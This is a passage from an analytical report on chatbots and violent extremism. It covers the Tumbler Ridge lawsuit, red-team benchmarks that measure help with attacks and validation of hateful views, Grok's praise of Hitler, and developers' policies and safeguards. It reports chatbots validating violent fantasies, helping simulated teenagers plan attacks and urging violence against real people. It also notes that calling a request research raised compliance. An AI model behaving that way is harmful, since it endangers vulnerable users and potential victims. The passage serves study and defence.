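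The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada fits the proposed mechanism more closely. The 18-year-old attacker killed eight people in February 2026 after talking with ChatGPT for more than a year. Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) describes their amended complaint, which draws on some of her 29,000 messages with the chatbot. After one violent remark, it replied, "I get why that's appealing to you." The plaintiffs argue that the fantasies she explored with ChatGPT fed her fixations until she began to plan real violence.

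OpenAI says the chatbot refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and advised her 500 times to get professional help, according to ABC News. If those figures cover the same conversations, it refused about once for every 16 messages. No court has yet tested either side's account. The attacker was already describing imaginary torture in the first month the complaint covers, so the chatbot may have strengthened an obsession without creating it. The plaintiffs also say it helped her plan, which makes the effect of its sympathy hard to isolate. The conversations described in the complaint concern violence for its own sake and include no praise of a terrorist group.

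### Why sceptics doubt the connection

Sceptics can point out that praise for terrorists is already plentiful and attacks are rare. If reading such praise readily made people violent, there should be far more attackers. Tech Against Terrorism once found 10,000 web addresses hosting verified terrorist content in 30 days, and each may have had many readers. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 2,944 attacks worldwide in a year, almost 22 per cent fewer than the year before, and 5,582 deaths, a fall of 28 per cent.

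The fall in attacks is weak evidence about chatbots, because the world total depends heavily on wars and insurgencies, and a few more lone attackers would hardly change it. The contrast between the amount of content and the number of attacks is more persuasive, and shows that praise seldom leads to violence, though not that it never does. A supporter of tighter rules could reply that chatbots, unlike web pages, respond to the user. The experiments give that reply some support, since conversation persuaded people more than written text did.

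The causes are hard to separate even in a case as well documented as Chail's. He had suffered childhood trauma and had an autism spectrum disorder. In the years before the offence he visited Amritsar, where he became angry about the 1919 massacre. His grandmother died, his twin sister left for university and the armed forces rejected him. He was depressed, and he identified with the villains of *Star Wars*. Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence and still could not say for certain when the psychosis began. Working out how much three weeks of messages had added would have been harder still.

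Comparing groups of people has a different problem, which is that someone who seeks out a chatbot playing a militant commander is more likely than most people to admire militants already. If a survey found that violent extremists had spent more time with such bots than other people had, the bots might have made them violent, or their existing interest in violence might have led them to the bots.

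On this evidence, a chatbot is more plausibly dangerous when it agrees with an isolated and angry user for months than when it calls a past attack "heroic". In both well-documented cases, a chatbot responded warmly to a person's own violent thoughts during long private exchanges, and neither case depended on praise for an established terrorist group. A developer who wants to prevent violence therefore has better reason to change how a chatbot responds when a user talks about hurting people than to delete every favourable opinion of a past attack.

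### What study could settle the question

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people who already sympathise with a violent group to one of three chatbots for six months: one that praises the group, one that discusses it neutrally and one that disagrees with it. Researchers would then compare the participants' support for violence, their contacts with the group and any offences they committed. Random assignment would prevent the results from being skewed by admirers of the group choosing chatbots that praise it. The neutral chatbot would help separate the effect of praise from the effect of companionship.

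No ethics committee should approve an experiment that exposes vulnerable people to six months of chatbot praise for terrorism. It would test whether the praise made them more dangerous, and the possible victims would include strangers who had never agreed to take part. Costello and colleagues would not let their participants publish posts in favour of a conspiracy theory. They also corrected the chatbot's falsehoods before anyone left, but a single debriefing might not undo six months of praise.

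The experiment would also have to be enormous if it measured attacks. Suppose that one sympathiser in 10,000 would normally attempt an attack during the study, and that the praising bot doubled the rate to two in 10,000. The researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would have to measure support for violence instead, which would not test whether that support leads to attacks.

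Safer studies could answer parts of the question. Researchers could test whether a chatbot that argues with admirers of a terrorist group makes them admire the group less. The result would give some indication of what praise might do, because the conspiracy experiments found effects of similar size in both directions. The benchmark that Windeler and Rice are developing uses simulated users in long conversations, some of which are about the glorification of attacks. It can show how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person without putting anyone at risk, but simulated users cannot be radicalised in the way a real person can.

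Researchers could also study the effects of changes in companies' rules. Allen notes that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are alike in most other ways. This would show something about the effect of losing the whole service, but little about the effect of extremist characters in particular.

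Studying chatbot companies' records is probably the most informative safe option. Researchers could compare the conversations of people who later planned attacks with those of users who had expressed similar grievances but never planned one. They could count how often the chatbot praised violence, agreed with a grievance or offered practical help, and see which was more common in the planners' conversations. They would need police records to identify the planners, and access to private conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong. The comparison might still mislead if the planners had asked for more praise of violence.

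## How often chatbots endorse or impersonate extremists

Most people who test chatbots for extremism ask them for help with an attack. The results are often alarming, but they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would call a past bombing heroic. A few testers have measured behavior closer to praise, such as whether a chatbot agrees with a hateful opinion or eggs on a user who is angry with someone.

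### Tests of help with attacks

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July. The organisation had put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. Each request was a single written question in English, and the testers never followed up or tried again after a refusal. They judged that about a third of the answers (32 per cent, according to DW) would help an attacker more than an easy web search.

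The models refused completely in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so judging responses by their opening words alone would have overstated the refusal rate. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when testers presented the same request as research.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two Mistral models ranked near the bottom, along with two open-weight models that had lost their safety training. The rankings are less certain than the overall result. The pilot covered 26 kinds of misuse, so if the testers spread their questions evenly, each model answered only three or four per kind. Tech Against Terrorism announced separate refusal rates for explosives and several other weapons, but none for propaganda or recruitment.

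In October the organisation reported that it had tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Some requests began with the user saying he was a terrorist. Three in five models failed, meaning that they either gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News.

This strict rule is reasonable for bomb-making, where one good answer may be enough to get people killed. But "three in five models failed" does not mean that three in five answers were dangerous. In an invented example, a model that gives a complete answer to one dangerous question in 200 handles 99.5 per cent of them safely, yet it has a 78 per cent chance of failing if testers ask it 300 such questions.

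Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that every model stripped of its safeguards failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its ordinary form and about three in a stripped version, which gave details on financing terrorism, carrying out attacks and promoting radical ideologies. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use. Promoting radical ideologies concerns propaganda, but writing propaganda at a user's request is different from giving a favourable opinion of a bombing to a user who only asks about it.

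Kitson adds that the organisation counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that promote models without censorship or safety measures. People want such models for many reasons, so the figure does not measure the number of extremist chatbots. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that extremist organisations were using these models. That chatbot may be the kind of purpose-built system that Hall had not come across by July 2025, but one example does not show how many people use such systems.

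Propaganda and recruitment feature more prominently in *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark of 3,840 prompts based on real extremist scenarios. *XGUARD* grades each answer on five levels, from harmless to highly dangerous, whereas many testers record only whether a model refused. A graded scale suits this subject because it can distinguish praise from a plan for an attack. But the prompts imitate people who set out to produce extremist material. Windeler and Rice consider this a gap, since a vulnerable user may drift into the subject without asking for such material.

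### Encouragement that nobody requested

In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested whether ten popular chatbots would help teenagers plan violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios involving school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

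The researchers collected 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Perplexity helped the supposed boys identify targets and weapons in every test, and Meta AI did so in 97 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses. Some headlines therefore reported that eight of the ten chatbots had failed because they regularly helped, while others reported that nine had failed because they did not reliably discourage the user.

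Character.AI's bots went further and encouraged violence in seven cases. One suggested shooting the chief executive of a health insurance company, and another suggested beating up a senator, although the user had not asked how to attack either man. If each service gave 72 responses and each case was a single response, the bots encouraged violence in about a tenth of their responses. The rate would be far lower across all the site's conversations, because these users had already brought up violence.

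Character.AI pointed out that its site carries disclaimers that all conversations are fictional. That is a fair answer when a villain boasts in an invented story, but a much weaker one when a bot tells a child to shoot a real person. Google and OpenAI replied that they had since released safer models, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

Gizmodo found the study limited in scope and statistical rigour, while Windeler and Rice cite its extensive checking by experts and human coders as an example to follow. Both comments are fair, since the coding was careful but could not make up for a small sample. The study is hard to apply to the dispute about praise mainly because the seven replies urged violence against living people, whereas the commander urges nothing.

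### Agreement with hateful opinions

Dukić and colleagues came closer to measuring endorsement. They tested six mainstream general-purpose chatbots, three companion services (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi) and Gab's chatbot Arya. Two analysts each held nine conversations with every system, covering antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, the analyst played a curious user, then one who already held extreme views, then one who wanted to act on such views.

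Each conversation lasted ten turns, and together they produced about 1,800 replies. Both analysts classified every reply and scored its risk from one to five. They recorded "uncritical validation" when a chatbot affirmed the user's opinion without challenging it, and "active encouragement" when it strengthened the extremist idea or urged the user to pursue it.

The nine mainstream systems uncritically validated the user in about a fifth of their replies, but they differed widely:

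| System | Replies that uncritically validated the user |
|---|---|
| Nomi | 48.9% |
| Replika | 42.5% |
| Gemini | 23.9% |
| Character.AI | 20.6% |
| Llama, through Meta AI | 19.4% |
| ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | Between 3.3% and 7.2% each |

Active encouragement was much rarer. The study's tables contain 25 such replies from the mainstream systems, or about 1.5 per cent, although its text gives the number as 48. Arya actively encouraged the user in 76 per cent of its replies, often by adding conspiracy theories he had not mentioned. These figures are the best published indication of how much a company's choices affect endorsement, because Arya and the mainstream chatbots received the same opening prompts and the subject of the conversation made little difference to the level of risk.

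None of the ten systems encouraged violence, and even Arya argued strongly against it. This seems inconsistent with the seven cases on Character.AI. The most likely explanation is that the CNN scenarios concerned attacks, while most of the institute's conversations concerned beliefs. However, nine replies from mainstream chatbots left violence unchallenged or treated it as a possible outcome, all in conversations with the user who wanted to act. Another nine directed the user to an extremist group or encouraged him to form one. Eight of these were about misogyny, and some replies on that subject recommended particular influencers and online communities.

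The results also depended on the length of the conversation. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim in the first few turns and adopted it by the tenth, so in those cases a tester who asked only one question would have recorded only the rejection.

The companion services may look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers set up the companion characters as loyal, "edgy" friends unafraid to speak the truth, which probably made agreement more likely. They also pressed harder when a chatbot began to give way. Newer models have replaced several of the systems they tested, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

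ChatGPT and Claude had the best results. Each gave 180 replies, none of which scored four or five for risk. If those replies were independent, the true rate of such replies could still be as high as one in 60. But they came from 18 conversations, and a chatbot that goes wrong in one turn is likely to go wrong in the next. Having no failures in 18 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15 per cent of conversations.

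The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run larger studies. In a study published in March 2025, it asked four models how far they agreed with 86 statements, many of them about Jews or Israel, and collected 34,400 answers. For an index published in January 2026, it held more than 25,000 conversations with six models about anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. Researchers asked the models whether they agreed with an idea, requested arguments on each side, or gave them an image or document to interpret. A model could score up to 100 by recognising ideas as harmful and explaining why. Claude scored highest, with 80, and Grok lowest, with 21.

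Models earned marks in the league for arguing back, so one that neutrally summarised an extremist pamphlet would lose marks without praising anyone. Grok's score of 21 therefore doesn't mean that it endorsed 79 per cent of what it read. Many people would also dispute whether anti-Zionist opinions belong on the same scale as extremist ones. A chatbot's ranking on extremism evidently depends a great deal on who designs the test. In contrast to the league's result, Dukić and colleagues gave Grok 4 the second-lowest average risk of their ten systems. They used only written conversation, while the league also used documents and images, and the versions of Grok may have differed.

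### Characters based on real killers

None of these testers repeated Hall's experiment by talking to a large number of militant characters. The institute's bots on Character.AI played friends, and the CNN study was about planning attacks. But Futurism reported in March 2026 that CNN had found during its investigation that Character.AI was still hosting bots explicitly modelled on real mass shooters, more than two years after Hall's article.

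The discovery shows that such characters exist but not what they tell people. Allen's conversations showed that a character's name can be a poor guide to what it says.

To judge how common impersonation is, a researcher would need the number of conversations with each character and a sample of the replies, both of which the company holds. The number of characters alone could mislead. Suppose a site has 500 extremist personas, of which 499 have had ten conversations each and one has had 100,000. Removing the 499 would look thorough but would affect fewer than 5 per cent of the conversations.

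### Grok's praise of Hitler

Grok, xAI's chatbot, publicly praised Adolf Hitler on 8 July 2025, though no one had set it up to play a Nazi. X users had brought Grok into a thread, by mentioning its account, about a post that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. When one of them asked which historical figure would best deal with such hatred, Grok named Hitler and wrote approvingly of how he would respond. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game villain. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

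xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the code that fed instructions to Grok on X. It said the underlying language model was not at fault. For 16 hours, the change had restored some old instructions that told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to prioritise matching earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, over answering responsibly. Elon Musk had already written that Grok was too eager to please.

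This explanation fits how chatbots compose replies, but it may be incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. The company removed that line on the day of the posts. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

A user wrote the commander character, whereas Grok's instructions came from the company and users supplied leading questions and an ugly thread. A rule aimed at people who create extremist personas would not have covered this episode. Grok's replies were also public, unlike the commander's. However, Hitler led a state, and his party is not on Britain's list of proscribed organisations, so Grok was praising an extremist but not, in the legal sense, supporting a terrorist group.

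xAI's explanation did not include the number of replies that praised Hitler or the total that Grok gave in those 16 hours, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It does show how quickly a rate can change. If somebody had tested Grok on X a week earlier and found no praise for Hitler, the result would have been accurate and already useless by 8 July. A provider that wants to rely on such tests has to repeat them whenever it alters the instructions, even if it leaves the model alone.

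### Why the rate of praise is hard to find

The benchmark that Windeler and Rice announced, now called Elevate, is the most likely to help. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks, helped to develop it. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation had tested 11 chatbots with Elevate by November 2026.

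Windeler and Rice describe a method in which researchers write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on what such people post publicly. Specialists who work with people leaving extremist movements check that the messages are realistic. Judges then score the whole simulated conversation against criteria that experts helped define. The developers planned to compare scores from AI and human judges, and to treat the experts' verdict as correct.

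Elevate is unusual in covering glorification of attacks. The table shows how each group of testers would probably have treated the commander's reply that the old bombing was heroic, if their prompts had produced it.

| Test | What the testers score | Would the reply count against the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark | Usable help for an attacker | No, because it contains no help |
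| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Help with an attack, and whether the chatbot encourages or discourages one | Probably not as help or encouragement, though it would not count as discouragement |
| Dukić and colleagues | Response to a user's hateful or extremist views | Yes, if the user had already praised the bombing |
| Anti-Defamation League | Whether the model recognises and counters a harmful idea | Probably |
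| *XGUARD* | Danger of the answer, on five levels | Probably, at a low level |
| Elevate | The chatbot's conduct over a whole conversation | Probably, though a good conversation might outweigh it |

Even when testers would count praise for an attack as a fault, they would usually combine it with other faults in one score. A low score might mean that a chatbot praised an attack, repeated a conspiracy theory or failed to object to one. To measure praise separately, testers would have to ask each chatbot the same question about a past attack many times, with and without telling it to play a militant, and while posing as a historian, a novelist and an admirer. Human coders would then have to distinguish replies that endorse the attackers from replies that report what their supporters think.

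If a chatbot praises an attack once in 1,000 replies, testers must collect about 3,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen even once. Such a test would still give only the rate for people who ask such questions. Suppose a militant character praises a bombing in half of its conversations, but only one conversation in a million involves such a character. The rate of praise would then be one in two among conversations with the character and one in two million among all conversations. Both figures would be accurate, and each side in the dispute could choose the one it preferred.

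The published figures suggest that the better general-purpose chatbots seldom agree when an ordinary user raises hateful ideas. They probably praise terrorists even less often, because an explicit terrorist subject is easier to recognise. Companion services seem to agree much more readily, and a chatbot whose provider wants it to express extremist opinions will probably do so most of the time. None of the published tests gives a rate for a case like the commander's, and failure rates on bomb-making questions cannot be used to estimate it.

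## What developers' rules forbid and allow

If a tester finds that a chatbot praised a bombing once in 1,000 replies, whether it malfunctioned depends on what its developer wanted it to do. Large AI companies publish usage policies, which are part of the contract with customers and limit how people may use a service. Some also publish a document describing how the model should answer.

In the commander's case, the second user only asks about an old bombing, so he has probably broken no usage policy, whatever the bot replies. Only a rule about the model's output clearly applies to the reply.

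According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers train their models on people's ratings of answers, partly to make them generate less text that breaks the developers' usage policies. Meta named terrorism among the risks it hoped to reduce this way in Llama 2, released in 2023.

### OpenAI's rule against praise

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". OpenAI's stated reason is that everyone has a right to safety and security. The policies do not define terrorism, list any groups or mention praise.

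OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition), a public description of how its models should behave, forbids them to create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". It allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion of such agendas in contexts like news reporting, historical analysis and education. This is a root-level rule, which means that neither users nor businesses building products on the models can switch it off.

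OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample requests. The model should answer questions about Islamic State factually but refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join. It can still explain how such pamphlets work and how families and teachers can counter them. Writing the pamphlet would break the rule even if the model added that it did not share the group's views.

The *Model Spec* also contains an exception for extremist content, which OpenAI classes as sensitive. The model may translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user supplies. A researcher can therefore paste in a propaganda leaflet and ask for a translation, but she cannot ask for a new leaflet to study, because OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for new material, even for research.

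OpenAI has revised the document three times since that edition. It announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. The rule on extremism is therefore probably the same in substance, though its wording may differ.

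### Anthropic's narrower wording

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It also forbids material support for organisations or individuals associated with any of these. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives 12 November 2026 as the date the current version took effect.

Anthropic's policy of June 2024 was broader on this point, with a rule that users must not "depict support" for such organisations or individuals. Read literally, that rule would have barred a novelist from asking for a scene in which a villager cheers a bomber. The later wording, "material support", is also used in the American statute, which does not cover independent praise. Anthropic has not adopted the statute's definition, but the change moves the policy's focus from showing support towards giving it.

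Whether the current policy covers praise depends on what "promote" means. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic forbids users to "glorify" graphic violence and the disruption of elections, but the ban on terrorism does not use that word. A lawyer could argue that the ban therefore does not cover simple praise. The more natural reading is that publishing praise for a bombing campaign promotes it, but receiving such praise in answer to a question does not.

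Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, covers what the models themselves produce. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but praising terrorists is not among them. For most other requests, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the possible harm against the benefit, including the educational or creative value of an answer. It suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message. If one of them could use the answer to kill many people, Claude should probably refuse all 1,000. Claude has much less reason to refuse a story containing a militant's speech if the story would help 999 of them and the other might merely enjoy the speech.

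Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character and virtue. Praise of terrorism is easier to check against OpenAI's rules, because a reader can compare a reply with a sentence in the *Model Spec*. Under Anthropic's approach, two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether Claude had weighed a request badly.

### Six companies compared

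The companies revise these texts often. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies has 14 entries since February 2021. The table gives the date of each text. The ones from Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI are from 2024 and 2025, so those companies may have replaced them.

| Text | Does it ban praise, or only incitement and help? | What does it bind? | Exceptions | How does it identify a terrorist group? |
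|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | Bans use for terrorism, without mentioning praise | The user | Case by case, for partners OpenAI approves | No list or definition |
| OpenAI, *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) | Bans praise, endorsement and help | The model's output | News, history and education; translating the user's own material | No list; depends on the agenda |
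| Anthropic, usage policy (November 2026) | Bans promotion, incitement, help and material support | The user, including businesses | None for fiction or research; possible special terms for governments | No list |
| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | No specific ban; Claude weighs harm and benefit | The model's output | Creative and educational value count in favour of answering | Claude's judgement |
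| Google, generative AI policy (December 2024) | Bans facilitating terrorism | The user | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes | No list |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy (April 2025) | Bans promoting and encouraging terrorism, as well as planning it | The user | None specific to terrorism | No list |
| Meta, rules for Facebook and Instagram (2024) | Bans glorification and support | What users post | Reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation | Meta's own list, which draws on US government lists |
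| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Bans promoting serious harm to human life; no separate rule on terrorist groups | The user | None specific to terrorism | No list |
| Character.AI, terms (2024) | Bans content that promotes terrorism | What users submit | None specific to terrorism, though the site labels chats as fiction | No list |

Only the *Model Spec* explicitly forbids a model from praising violent extremists. The other companies may train their models to avoid such praise, as Character.AI said it did, but customers can't learn from these texts exactly where the limit is.

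Meta's rules for its social networks are the only ones in the table that rely on a list of groups. Such lists are common in social media because thousands of moderators must reach the same decision about the same group. A chatbot developer needs a list less, since a model can classify a group by what it has done. But without a list, nobody outside the company can predict how its model will classify a small armed movement in a country that few of its staff know.

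The exception for research is the narrowest. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission before anyone bypasses its safeguards by instructing a model to produce harmful output. Anyone who repeated Hall's experiment on either company's service without asking first could lose their account. These rules make it easier to tell testers from attackers, but they also give a company some control over who may check its products.

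Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the behaviour guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other models to grade the answers. It found significant and consistent differences between the guidelines and what the models did. The prompts covered the guidelines as a whole, so the result does not show how often models break the rule on extremism.

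### Further than the criminal law

OpenAI's rule prohibits much praise that no court could punish. Hall found no terrorism offence in a private exchange like the commander's, but a model that followed the *Model Spec* would not write the reply. The rule also applies to users in the United States, where the First Amendment protects people who offer such praise. It can cover praise for a lone attacker's cause, which falls outside the British offences of supporting a proscribed organisation.

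British law is wider than OpenAI's rule in one respect, because its definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause. Ministers could therefore proscribe a group that has never tried to hurt anyone, and expressing support for that group might be an offence under section 12(1A). OpenAI's rule covers only agendas that promote violence. OpenAI also wants its models to operate within local law, which might also forbid such support, but it would then have to decide whether a model's private reply can break that law.

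The companies justify their rules by the harm they want to prevent. Anthropic aims to keep its products from contributing to "real-world harm" and says its policy balances that aim with beneficial uses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for the behaviour of increasingly capable systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* concentrates on users who may be planning violence, whom the company may ban. None of this explains why a model should withhold an opinion about a decades-old bombing from an adult who asks for one. A better explanation may be that a screenshot of the praise could harm the company far more than a refusal would.

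A company also has more freedom than a legislator to restrict speech that stops short of calling for violence. A user whose request is refused can still find the same opinion in a library, while someone convicted of a terrorism offence may spend years in prison. A rule that would be far too broad as a criminal law can therefore be reasonable as an instruction to a model, though it is less reasonable if every large developer adopts it.

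### A historian's question

All the companies' rules allow a model to answer a historian who asks why the commander's organisation attracted followers. A useful answer has to describe the attraction, which might have included pride, protection, wages or revenge. It remains a depiction as long as the model attributes the beliefs to the people who held them. For example, the model can write that "recruits saw the bombers as defenders of their town", but if it leaves out "recruits saw" and calls the bombers defenders, it adopts the recruits' view.

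OpenAI asks for more than attribution when its model quotes propaganda. In one of its examples, a user wants to see a dehumanising slogan and learn why it is harmful. The model may quote the slogan if the answer labels it as propaganda and explains the harm. The model breaks the rule if it adds only a note that the slogan was common at the time, even though that isn't an endorsement. A historian may find the added criticism tiresome, but it stops the model from becoming a convenient source of slogans.

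The right answer can also depend on who is asking. In another example, a user writes that he has been considering joining Islamic State because the group defends traditions. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model describes the usual stages of joining. The model should instead discourage him without lecturing and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. A description of those stages would be a good answer for the historian.

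OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, so the model has to rely on what the user has written. The fifteen-year-old who admires the group would therefore get the same answer as the historian if he asked the same question and gave no sign of his admiration. This is a limitation of the rule, but requiring all users to prove they are scholars would be worse.

### A novelist's character

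OpenAI's exceptions offer little help to a novelist who wants to write a believable extremist. The rule on erotica and gore makes an exception for "artistic" contexts, but the rule on extremism mentions only news, history and education. These are only examples, so fiction may still qualify. On a strict reading, however, a character's speech praising a bombing counts as praise, and OpenAI says that adding a disclaimer does not make such content acceptable.

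A sensible way to apply the rule is to ask whether someone could take the passage out of the story and use it as propaganda. A scene in which the commander boasts to his daughter, and she notices what he leaves out, would lose most of its meaning outside the book, but a polished two-page manifesto would work just as well on a recruiter's website, even if it was written in a character's name. The novelist can still write a man who sincerely believes he was right, and let readers see him as others do.

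Anthropic's constitution offers a clearer principle, although it appears among the rules on honesty. It distinguishes sincere assertions, which Claude makes as its own, from performative ones, which both sides understand are not Claude's own views. Lines of dialogue are performative, so they do not commit Claude to the commander's opinions. They could still do harm, and Claude still has to consider whether a user is using fiction as cover for something else.

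### Building the commander

A user who sets up the commander asks for much the same voice as the novelist does, but without a story. Nobody in the conversation contradicts the commander, and the person who talks to him may not know why his author made him. When he calls the bombing heroic, he says so directly to the user. The character is fictional, but the bombing and the organisation may be real.

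Under the *Model Spec*, a persona cannot override a root-level rule, so the model could play a retired militant but should not praise his group's violent agenda in that role. The character could describe what he believed at the time, admit that he is proud and answer questions about his life. It is unclear exactly when a proud character starts to praise an agenda, and OpenAI's examples do not help because none involves a character. Mowshowitz thinks many of the examples added in October 2026 have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases.

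OpenAI's rules are simpler for teenagers. In December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse to take part in violent immersive roleplay. ChatGPT should therefore refuse to play the commander for a fifteen-year-old, whether or not the character praises the bombing. This rule fits the evidence on long, private conversations better than a ban on a particular opinion does, but it works only if OpenAI knows the user's age.

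Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits input, including users of other companies' products built on Claude. The persona's author might break it by promoting terrorism, but a description of a proud commander is weak evidence of that, especially if the author meant it as a joke. Character.AI's ban on submitting content that promotes terrorism has the same weakness. To prevent the chatbot's reply, a company needs a rule that covers what the chatbot says.

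### The model's own opinion

When a user asks the model for its opinion of a banned group, outside any story or role-play, praising the group would be a clear endorsement and would break OpenAI's rule. The model can still describe the group's history, aims and attacks, and the reasons people give for supporting or opposing it.

The model can also separate the group's cause from its methods. If the group fought for independence, the model might explain the arguments on both sides and treat independence as a legitimate subject of debate, while describing the killing of civilians as wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its opinions on divisive political questions, as a professional dealing with the public would be. That reticence suits the question of independence, but it could look like indifference if the model extended it to the killings.

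These rules treat opinions unequally, since the model may condemn the group but not praise it. Most people would want that for Islamic State, but fewer would want it for every movement that some government has called terrorist.

### One category for many movements

Some critics find the developers' category too crude, while others find it too political. In an article for VOX-Pol, Czerwinsky and Macdonald object that a generic category obscures the differences between movements, and they want separate tests for each kind of extremism. The wording of the rules partly supports this objection. OpenAI's rule concerns "extremist agendas", but networks that pursue violence for its own sake have no agenda in the usual sense. A model could celebrate a school shooter to an admiring user without praising any political programme. The rule on extremism fits that reply badly, though other rules, such as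 those on encouraging violence, might cover it.

The opposite complaint is that the rule takes sides. Libertarian Guide's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* calls the *Model Spec* "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and quotes the rule on extremism as an example. The rule does not stop a model from praising governments at war or movements against dictators, though they also promote violence. This would weaken a reply that OpenAI could make, that it objects to violence rather than to any opinion. Who falls under the rule depends on the word "extremist", which OpenAI does not define there.

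Changing a rule to answer one criticism tends to strengthen the other. A developer who wrote separate rules for jihadists, the extreme right and violent misogynists would catch more coded praise, but would also have to decide where each movement ends and ordinary politics begins. Adopting a government's list of terrorist groups would make the rule more predictable, but it would leave out lone attackers, and the list could change overnight, as Britain's did in the case of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham.

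A developer could instead forbid its model to praise the deliberate killing of civilians, whoever did it. This rule would cover the Christchurch attacker, the school shooter and, if it targeted civilians, the commander's bombing, and the developer wouldn't have to judge their causes. It would also stop the model from defending the Allied bombing of German cities in the Second World War, which historians still debate. An exemption for states at war would allow that debate, but it would require the political judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

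## How the safeguards work and where they fail

To enforce a rule against praising terrorists, a company must distinguish the commander's praise from a historian's summary or a novelist's dialogue. Companies use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers (models that score text against a category, such as support for terrorism), and later detection and disruption of misuse. A character site can also check each character before publishing it, and any provider can give its model standing instructions or report a user to the police.

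### Screening a new character

When the first user creates the commander, the site receives a name, a picture and a few sentences of description. It can publish the character, reject it or hold it for a person to read. A list of forbidden names would catch a bot called Osama bin Laden but miss a commander with an invented name. A classifier would have only the description of a retired militant who is proud of his past, which could also fit a character in a war novel. The commander has not yet praised anything, so the site has to guess what the character will say.

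Safeguards miss even easy cases, such as the mass-shooter bots that CNN found on Character.AI. A site could reject every militant character, but it would lose the one that a youth worker needs for training. It would probably do better to publish the characters it is unsure about and check their conversations more closely.

### Training the model to refuse or step out of a role

When the second user asks about the bombing, the model receives the commander's description and the conversation so far. It may praise the bombing in character, stay in character without praising it, step out of the role to discuss it, or refuse to answer. Training makes some of these responses more likely but doesn't rule any out.

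OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, introduced a training method called safe completions. This method rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can, whereas older methods taught it to either answer fully or refuse. A model trained this way might let the commander recall his life and his reasons for joining but leave out the praise.

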